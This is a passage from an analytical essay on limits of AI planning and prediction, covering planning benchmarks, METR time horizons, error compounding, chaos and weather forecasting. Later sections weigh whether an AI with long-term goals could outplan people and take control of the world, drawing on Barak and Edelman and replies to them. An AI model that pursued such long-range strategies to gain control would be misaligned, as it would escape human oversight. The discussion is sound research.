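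Finally, Gwern argues that small advantages can decide a contest. He calculates that a chess program with a 94% chance of winning each game against Magnus Carlsen would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The effect depends on the size of the advantage and the number of games. A player with a 51% chance of winning each game wins 52% of five-game matches, and 74% of matches lasting 1,001 games. A business that makes thousands of similar decisions can accumulate a small advantage, but a government has less opportunity to do so when deciding whether to start a war, because it makes that decision rarely.

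A small advantage also helps much less when there is no opponent. Being slightly better than other researchers may win you a prize, but it doesn't make a disease any easier to cure. Gwern has a good answer to people who infer from complexity theory that AI will be weak. He accepts that complexity theory shows neither people nor machines are omnipotent, but says that establishing a tighter limit requires a much more detailed analysis of particular tasks.

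### When no shortcut is known

Well-designed encryption is the clearest case where these methods seem to fail. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 5 trillion years on average to find the right one. A machine a trillion times faster would need about five years, but the data's owner can defeat it by using a 256-bit key, which takes very little extra computation.

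Heuristics can't guide a search for the key to a good cipher, because a key with one wrong bit produces the same kind of nonsense as a completely wrong key. An attacker can't tell whether a guess is close, or work out half of the key and check it before starting on the rest, so each failed attempt rules out only one key. Nobody has proved that ciphers must be this hard to break, but people have tried publicly for decades without finding a practical shortcut for the best ones.

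Attackers can often get round a cipher they can't break. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods the US National Security Agency used, as revealed by Edward Snowden's leaks, including intercepting computers in the post to tamper with them, stealing keys and tapping cables that carried unencrypted data. So a goal that is practically impossible to reach by one route can be fairly easy to reach by another.

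To find out whether a real problem is more like delivering parcels or guessing a key, you can change a good plan slightly and see whether it remains good. You can also solve small versions of the problem both in parts and as a whole, and compare the results. If performance keeps rising as a planner gets more computation, its heuristics are finding something useful. Lasting differences between experts and beginners also suggest that the problem is more like delivering parcels, because practice doesn't make people better at guessing random keys.

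None of these tests shows how much room for improvement is left, because that requires knowing a limit on how good a result can be. Such a limit is known for the tour of 1,904,711 places, so we know that no intelligence could shorten the 2007 route by more than 0.0474%, but nobody has a comparable figure for running a company or winning a war.

Such tests are also much harder to run outside games and logistics. AlphaZero was given the exact rules of chess and could play millions of practice games. A company can try out prices in a few shops, but it can't repeat a merger to see whether another plan would have worked better. It can compare plans in a simulation, but the results may depend more on the simulation's assumptions than on how a real merger would go.

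## How well do current AI systems plan, and what makes them better?

Suppose you ask a language model to organise a conference. It might plan badly by booking the hall before it knows how many people are coming. It might plan sensibly but not know that the hall is closed on Sundays. It might also copy the date wrongly into one of 200 invitations, or send only 120 and report that it has finished.

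*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) distinguishes *planning* (deciding which steps to take, and in what order) from *knowledge* (of what the steps involve and how to combine them) and *execution* (carrying them out). A long job also takes *persistence* (keeping track of the goal and working until the job is done). Most tests of planning measure several of these at once, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model plans badly.

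### PlanBench and the first reasoning models

AlphaZero plans by searching a tree of moves, whereas a language model usually writes a plan as text, and for years language models did this badly. Much of the early evidence came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and Kambhampati, 2022) pointed out that most claims about models' planning rested on common-sense tasks, where a model might recall a plan from its training data. Its benchmark uses problems like those in the International Planning Competition, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. The best models of the time did poorly at producing plans for these problems. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) also tested whether a model's suggestions could help a person or a conventional planning program.

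PlanBench gives the model all the rules, so it requires little outside knowledge. It was also fairly easy. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that its block problems involve at most five blocks and have solutions of at most 16 steps. Even so, progress was slow until September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that o1 did far better than its competitors but was still far from solving every problem. The paper also raised questions about o1's running cost and whether its answers could be relied on without a guarantee.

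### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that the researchers could make larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models did well with a few discs, but their success rate fell to about zero by ten discs. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle barely helped. The researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve planning problems.

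Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He objected that the models couldn't have written out the longest solutions. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves. At roughly ten tokens a move (a token is a word or part of one), that is over 300,000 tokens, and the models could write only about 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that would print the moves, the models he tried could write one. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. The scoring still counted these as failures by the models.

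The unsolvable puzzles were clearly a mistake in the test. The output limit explains less than Lawsen suggested, because the models also failed with ten discs, which take only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens. Sinha and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that the models made mistakes while carrying out the plan. They followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong, so they evidently had it. A large Tower of Hanoi is mostly a test of execution, because there is a simple rule for choosing the next move.

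That explanation doesn't cover all of Apple's results. One model solved a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Errors that build up over a long solution can hardly explain a failure on the shorter puzzle. The model may have seen fewer river-crossing puzzles in training, or it may have planned badly.

### Language models against planning programs

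Corrêa and colleagues have since extended their comparison to models from 2026. They created 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, including stacking blocks, delivering packages, operating lifts and the box-pushing game Sokoban. The hardest were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. (*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) credits the models with solving tasks of this size, but Corrêa and colleagues say only that the test included them.)

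Each language model had to write out a complete plan without tools, and a separate program checked every step. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. Corrêa and colleagues then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner but meant that words like "drive" and "truck" no longer gave the language models a hint.

| System | Type | Tasks solved | With random names |
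|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | Planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of the tasks, compared with 65% for Scorpion Maidu and 63% for DecStar, which each won a track of the 2023 competition, so it can certainly plan in some sense. But its lead is small and varies by domain. It solved 44 of 45 tasks about making and serving sandwiches, compared with 31 for the best planner. It solved only 16 tasks about planetary rovers, compared with 34 for the best planner, and 15 in Sokoban, compared with 22. Using the best of the three planners in each domain would solve 253 tasks,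 eight more than Gemini did. Adding Gemini to the choice would bring the total to 282.

Recall of similar problems from training does not seem to explain Gemini's success on puzzles with random names. Gemini may have used recall in four of the eight domains, which it regularly recognised from their structure, but it should then have done much worse in the four it never recognised. Random names reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

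GPT-5 wrote the longest valid plan, which had 1,729 steps and solved a lift problem. But a long plan isn't necessarily hard to find. In block-stacking problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the stacks from the bottom up, which is the efficient method Bylander described in 1994. Any plan that worked passed the test. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say conventional planners are still decisively better at it.

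Conventional planners also need far fewer computing resources. They used one processor core and 8 gibibytes of memory, and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gibibytes of memory on specialised chips, and Corrêa and colleagues say that language models use orders of magnitude more energy. But someone has to translate a problem into a formal language before a conventional planner can start, while a language model can work from an ordinary description.

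### How errors compound

If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is therefore

H = ln s / ln p

If every step is equally difficult, errors are independent and the model never corrects one, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has an even chance of completing 693 steps, and with 99.99%, about 6,930.

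Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in 2023 to argue that language models were doomed, because even a tiny error rate eventually ruins a long answer. Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to argue for optimism, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% accuracy per step can handle tasks four times as long, although its score on a single-step test rises by less than one point. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing on short tests while the length of task a model can complete grows exponentially.

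Correcting mistakes has the same effect as making fewer of them. If a model with 99% accuracy per step noticed and repaired nine errors out of ten, it would have an even chance of completing 693 steps, the same as a model with 99.9% accuracy that repaired none. This works for a bug that the model can fix when a test fails, but not for an email it has already sent to the wrong person.

To measure execution alone, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, it gets one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Without written reasoning, nearly all the models they tested got the first step right. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns.

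The models also became less accurate as they went on, so their errors were not independent. Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another on turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better when the earlier answers were correct, but wrong answers still made them less accurate. Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

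Written reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add even four without it, while R1, the reasoning model built on V3, could add over 100. With at least 80% accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the formula applied, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900.

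Adding numbers is much simpler than most work. A model can add them in any order and never has to choose between several reasonable actions. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing long real-world tasks. But their experiment shows that a model with a perfect plan can still fail, and that better execution alone can make a model look like a better planner.

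### Is there a fixed limit on reasoning depth?

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) claims that training can't overcome some of these failures in transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models. According to the thesis, a transformer's accuracy falls faster than exponentially beyond a certain depth of reasoning, and no amount of training can change that depth.

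The argument depends on the assumption that each step of reasoning can carry only a limited amount of information through the network. The number of layers and their width determine that amount, regardless of what the network has learned, so anyone could calculate the limit before using the model. Guo reports limits between 19 and 31 for twelve architectures. Further training on solutions of the ideal length recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy.

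GPT-5 has written a valid plan with 1,729 steps, so "depth" here can't mean the number of steps in a written plan. A model that writes down a running total can reread it at the next step, so it has to carry very little forward. If the theorem is right, it may matter mostly for problems where such notes don't help much. It also concerns what a transformer can do by itself. Guo reports that systems using tools do better than o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on a difficult software benchmark, at about a third of the cost per task.

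### METR's task time horizon

Counting steps works for puzzles, but nobody can say how many steps it takes to repair a piece of software, so METR uses time instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which is based on their paper, reports that AI agents have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

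METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has the model attempt the same tasks, fits a curve to its success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A four-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, though the model may finish such a task in ten minutes.

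These tasks require knowledge, planning, execution and persistence, so the horizon is a good summary of what an agent can get done but a poor measure of planning. A model that has memorised more programming libraries can have a longer horizon without planning any better.

METR's 2025 paper found that the time horizon had been doubling about every seven months. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong discussion from 2026, put the growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since, which is a doubling every 3.6 months. The discussion also included a prediction that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning.

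By May 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the limits of the best models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, METR published new results on a set of tasks that includes much longer ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in the same week, so the one-week figure may already be out of date.

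A tenfold increase in task length doesn't necessarily add the same amount of difficulty each time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the exponential growth in time horizons may reflect how the tasks happened to be distributed.

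### The reliability gap

An employer would rarely accept work that was wrong half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. If a model failed at a constant rate for every minute of human work, its success would fall exponentially with task length, and the two horizons would have a fixed ratio:

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

If a model failed at a constant rate throughout a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, cites a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes on the same set of tasks. For GPT-5, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. A constant rate would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes.

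Compounding errors therefore don't explain the whole gap. The models fail at some short tasks and succeed at some very long ones, so something other than length must make tasks difficult for them. Suppose a model is bad at one task in five, and its chance of success halves with every 10 minutes of human work on those tasks but only every 7 hours on the rest. Its 80% horizon would then be 26 minutes and its 50% horizon 4 hours 45 minutes, very close to the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. Such a model would need to improve on the tasks it is bad at much more than it would need a lower error rate across the board.

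Repeating a task is another way to measure reliability. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet analysis test correctly in all five attempts. If every attempt at every question had the same chance of success, that chance would be 91%. More likely, the model nearly always gets some questions right and often gets others wrong. If so, repeating the task will not help much with the hard ones.

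### Long tasks in real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents succeed at the company's own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

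In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. He estimates that the 80% horizon for real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI estimate for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

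Part of this difference comes from how people time the tasks. METR's testers are skilled but new to the project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times as fast. If so, a three- or fourfold difference remains, probably because a benchmark needs tasks with a clear right answer and much real work doesn't have one. Naam is right that one shouldn't read METR's horizon as the length of job a company can hand over. His comparison is weaker evidence on whether AI is improving quickly, since OpenAI's own success rates on longer tasks at least doubled in seven months.

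The research firm SemiAnalysis found low success rates on long professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed only 12% of them, at an average of 51 dollars per attempt, or about 430 dollars per completed task. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 10.9% at 16 dollars per attempt, or about 150 dollars per completed task. Every model scored zero in law.

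These results can't show how much of the failure came from planning. In the finance tasks, for example, an agent had to search thousands of files for the information it needed, so it could fail by overlooking a relevant file. SemiAnalysis also says safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Without the three fields where the filters intervened, Astra came first.

### The software around the model

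ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests whether a system can plan without being told the rules. It consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the actions do and what counts as winning, and then plan accordingly. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI model at the time of release scored 0.5%.

By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard *harness*, the software that shows the model the state of the game and carries out its moves. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's context-management features. These features control which parts of a long session stay in the model's input. Since the model was the same in both cases, much of what looked like an inability to learn or plan was a problem with keeping track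 of a long game. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models fairly, but the higher score is a better guide to what a complete system can do.

Sinha and colleagues saw a similar effect on a smaller scale. Models that didn't reason in writing became more accurate when the researchers removed earlier turns, and the mistakes in them, from the history. This worked better than other simple remedies, such as asking a model to check its own answers, which didn't fully solve the problem, or taking a majority vote among several attempts, which helped only slightly.

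A system can also avoid carrying out a long series of steps itself by writing a program, as Lawsen's models did for the Tower of Hanoi. A computer can then carry out the 32,767 moves without error. For the same reason, Corrêa and colleagues suggest combining language models with conventional planners. The language model could turn an ordinary description into a formal problem, and the planner could search for a solution and guarantee that it follows the rules. The guarantee covers only the formal problem, so if the language model left out that the hall closes on Sundays, the planner could book it for a Sunday.

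Better training has probably contributed more than any of these techniques. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 solved 20 of their tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, and they attribute most of this increase to training for problems that require reasoning. Developers do this training mainly with reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this is why models have improved so much at mathematics and programming.

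METR's November tests also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on these. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. A developer can have a model attempt a million programming problems and reward it whenever the program works, but it might take months to find out whether one proposed line of research was any good.

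## How far ahead can the consequences of a plan be predicted?

A planner that searches perfectly can still fail if it is wrong about what its actions will lead to, and small errors about the present often grow into large errors about the future. Suppose a forecast starts with an error e₀, which doubles every T days. After t days the error is

e₀ × 2^(t/T)

so a forecaster who can tolerate an error of at most E can look ahead T × log₂(E/e₀) days.

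If the error's doubling time T is two days and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 100%, a starting error of 1% allows a forecast of about 13 days. Measuring the present a thousand times more precisely extends this to about 33 days. A thousand is roughly 2¹⁰, so the better measurements add about ten doublings, or 10T, whatever the starting error was.

Scientists call a system *chaotic* if small errors grow in this way, even if its laws involve no randomness. T depends on the system, so chaos doesn't set a single limit on prediction. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives two extremes in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). When nerve cells behave chaotically, errors typically grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) in less than a second. In the slow flow of rock in the Earth's mantle, the same growth probably takes at least 100,000 years.

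### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works out a limit on prediction that applies to any intelligence. He imagines a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. Two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance apart hit the curved edge of a disc at slightly different angles, so they bounce off in slightly different directions. When they reach the next disc, they are at least five times as far apart.

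Suppose a ball bounces between discs, and each bounce multiplies the error in its predicted position by about five. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. By then the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disc. Improving the starting measurement from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, a millionfold gain, adds fewer than nine bounces. Quantum mechanics rules out measuring much more precisely than that, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

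Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and return it to them, so they rarely need to predict its path among the discs. His calculation shows a limit on predicting the ball's path. He concludes that chaos also limits a player's abilities, but the calculation doesn't show how many points a player can score by avoiding the unpredictable parts of the table.

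### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best-studied case. The usual estimate that nobody can forecast it more than about two weeks ahead goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason for a limit, which researchers now call the "real" butterfly effect. Small eddies change faster than large weather systems, so errors at smaller scales grow faster.

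This means that more precise measurements extend the forecast even less than the doubling formula implies. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds 5 days to the forecast, the next adds 2.5, the next 1.25 and so on. The total gain can never exceed 10 days, even with nearly perfect measurements.

Estimates of how far ahead weather can be predicted vary. In 2019, forecasts of day-to-day weather reached roughly ten days ahead. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues calculated that year that a nearly perfect model, with the starting error cut to a tenth, would add at most five days. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) records that other researchers questioned their methods. In experiments with detailed physical models, errors stopped growing after about 17 days at middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

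### What AI weather models add

Since about 2022, neural networks trained on roughly 40 years of past weather have matched or beaten the best physics-based forecasts on many measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Some earlier researchers had thought this hopeless, and by one estimate it would require 10³⁰ years of training data.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the networks' success to gaps in their training data. The data contain little about small, fast processes, so the networks learn the average effect of these processes without the rapid error growth that comes with them. The researchers tested this on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. Networks trained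 on the full data behaved much more like the system itself, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model. Forecasts from the version with 24-hour steps were useful for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps. But the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so its errors have more chances to build up. This makes the comparison weaker evidence than the result from the artificial system.

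Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. They concluded that such models struggle to reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid early growth of small errors. Their evidence is thin, because they used a single starting date and three of the models began with small-scale errors about as large as they could get. Only the fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with errors small enough for rapid growth to be visible, and it showed none.

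The atmosphere has a butterfly effect even if a model of it doesn't. But in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) argue that small-scale errors may matter less to large weather systems than meteorologists thought. They adjusted the starting weather given to GraphCast, another AI model, until its forecast matched what had happened. Across 732 starting times in 2020, these adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of cases, they adjusted the starting weather to fit 32 days of later weather, and the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

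Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the outcome. The adjustments may also compensate for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim started Pangu-Weather from the adjusted weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. So part of the improvement carries over to another model, but most seems specific to GraphCast.

If the limit for predicting large weather systems is between two weeks and a month, the best possible forecaster could predict them one and a half to three times as far ahead as the ten-day forecasts of 2019. That would be a valuable improvement, but it would not help a planner that needed to know the weather on a particular day next year.

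### Prediction also needs data

Better reasoning can't replace missing observations. If you toss a biased coin 100 times, your estimate of how often it lands heads will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. Reducing that error to 1 point takes about 2,500 tosses, however carefully you analyze the first 100.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses this kind of limit against Bostrom's argument that a machine could rapidly make itself superintelligent. He describes an ideal predictor that follows Bayes' theorem,

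P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

where H is a hypothesis, D is the data, and P(H|D) is the probability of the hypothesis once the predictor has seen the data. Such a predictor can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but no calculation is better than a perfect one.
- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start with a better *prior*, P(H), the probability it gives the hypothesis before seeing any data. But it has no intelligent way to choose a better one without learning something from the world.
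- It can get better data, which means interacting with whatever it wants to predict.

Benthall concludes that a machine can't become a much better predictor just by rewriting its own code. He says his argument is not decisive, and it leaves two large gaps. A machine could still collect more data or buy more hardware, and it may be far from making perfect use of the data it already has. The AI weather models learned mostly from records meteorologists had collected over decades, and still found better ways to forecast from them.

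### Barak and Edelman's case against long-range strategy

In the 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply the limits of prediction to AI. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and hacking, but doubt that it will gain control of the world by outplanning everyone.

Barak and Edelman's argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. A bridge design or a piece of software is short-term in their sense, even if it takes months, because others can test the result. A company's strategy for the next decade is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until it has been carried out. An AI with long-term goals would have to compete against people who use short-term AI for engineering, hacking and defence. They therefore think it would need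 a large advantage in strategy itself, and they give three main reasons to doubt that it would have one.

Skill matters less as the planning horizon grows. Over a few days, a sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one. Over several months, both do about as well as looking up the average for the time of year. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, where many people react to one another. They quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice that forecasters concentrate on questions in a "Goldilocks zone", where effort helps most.

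The second is that society doesn't choose its cleverest people as leaders. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's cognitive test scores from army entrance examinations.

| Occupation | Score above average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 |
| Mayor | 0.6 |
| Chief executive, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 |
| Member of parliament | 0.7 |
| Chief executive, 250 employees or more | 0.85 |
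| Lawyer or judge | 0.9 |
| Economist | 1.0 |
| Doctor | 1.2 |

The heads of the largest companies earned about three times as much as doctors but scored lower. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

Long-range strategy is hard to train. If a system gets its reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through 50 steps. A company also can't repeat a decade to try another strategy. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful AI mainly on short tasks. They see no reason why systems trained this way should all develop long-term goals, or be especially good at pursuing them.

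When they wrote this, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used it to produce models that complete tasks that take people about a week, so the training problem was less severe than it looked. But most of those tasks have results that a computer can check, unlike a ten-year strategy.

### How far ahead can people forecast human affairs?

Tetlock's research gives some support to both sides. For about two decades he collected political and economic forecasts from nearly 300 experts. On average, the forecasts were little more accurate than chance and less accurate than simple statistical rules. Their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away.

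In a later forecasting tournament, however, Tetlock and his colleagues identified "superforecasters", who were consistently more accurate than other participants and predicted events 300 days ahead better than ordinary forecasters predicted events 100 days ahead. Skill tripled how far ahead people could predict, a bigger gain than Barak and Edelman's account suggests, although 300 days is still well short of five years.

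How quickly accuracy falls also depends on the subject. Tetlock and others checked experts' forecasts of events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists had been better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

AI systems are harder to test over such periods, because nobody can check a ten-year forecast from a model released this year until 2036. Researchers can test the model on past events instead, but then they have to make sure its training data didn't include the outcomes.

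### What leaders' test scores leave out

The Swedish scores are weak evidence that intelligence stops being useful. Suppose a company values ten unrelated traits equally, including intelligence, charisma and patience, and appoints a chief executive who is three standard deviations above average on the total. That person will on average be 3/√10, or 0.95, standard deviations above average on each trait. Intelligence would be as useful as the other traits at every level, yet the chief executive's intelligence score would look much like the Swedish scores. AI Impacts makes a similar point, that a trade-off between intelligence and something like charisma could explain the figures.

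Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 to 0.85. Barak and Edelman count decisions that involve more people as having a longer horizon. By their standard, chief executives' scores rise with the horizon, contrary to the pattern they see between occupations.

The data cover only people, so they can't show what would happen if a leader could read every document in a company each morning. Barak and Edelman are right that there is little evidence for brilliant ten-year strategies that nobody else could understand, but we can infer little from the lack of such evidence among people about a mind far outside the human range.

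*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos often imply that humans can't plan effectively either. Chaos would protect humans from a better planner only if humans had already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, which is very hard to show. The success of AI weather models suggests that useful patterns remain even in a field that scientists have studied intensively, but it doesn't show how many remain in politics or business.

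### Predicting averages

Chaos can make details unpredictable while averages remain predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. If 100,000 houses each have a one in 1,000 chance of catching fire this year, independently of one another, an insurer can expect about 80 to 120 fires without knowing which houses will burn. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) points out that we can also predict some human behaviour long in advance.

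Barak and Edelman can accept all this, because they think simple rules are enough to predict what remains predictable. An insurer, for example, doesn't need exceptional intelligence to work out the average number of fires. AI Impacts replies that finding the best rules and knowing when to use them may take a lot of skill. Chaos reduces the benefit of each further gain in intelligence.

Averages also help most with events that happen often. A particular war or invention happens only once, and it may change the averages. An insurer with perfect records of past house fires would still badly underestimate future fires if a new kind of battery started setting houses alight.

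### Steering without a long forecast

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting when anyone will open a window. It measures the temperature and turns on the heating when the room gets too cold. It needs frequent measurements and a heater powerful enough to replace the heat lost through the open window.

The same method works when errors grow exponentially. A small tilt in a one-metre pole balanced on your hand doubles about every 0.18 seconds if you don't correct it. Nobody could place the pole accurately enough for it to stand by itself for ten seconds, because any error would double about 55 times. But if you adjust your hand every tenth of a second, the tilt grows by only about half between adjustments, so you can keep the pole up for minutes while looking less than a second ahead.

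People can control some chaotic systems without measuring them. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, which can move chaotically. Shaking it fast enough forces it into a stable upright position. AI Impacts suggests that people can partly control the weather too, by methods such as seeding clouds, if they adjust their actions every day as new errors grow.

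A planner does not have to foresee every step of a long plan if it can correct its course along the way. A company can aim for a distant goal and adjust its course each month, much as a search algorithm replans. But correction has the same limits as replanning, and late feedback can make things worse. If a shower takes 30 seconds to respond, and someone keeps turning the tap, the water will swing between too cold and too hot.

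Frequent correction is also less of a problem for Barak and Edelman's argument than it first appears. A planner that checks its progress every month carries out a series of short tasks with measurable results, and Barak and Edelman expect people to have AI systems that are very good at such tasks. On their view, the advantage would go to whoever had the best short-term systems, not necessarily to an AI with goals of its own.

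### Choosing actions that work in many futures

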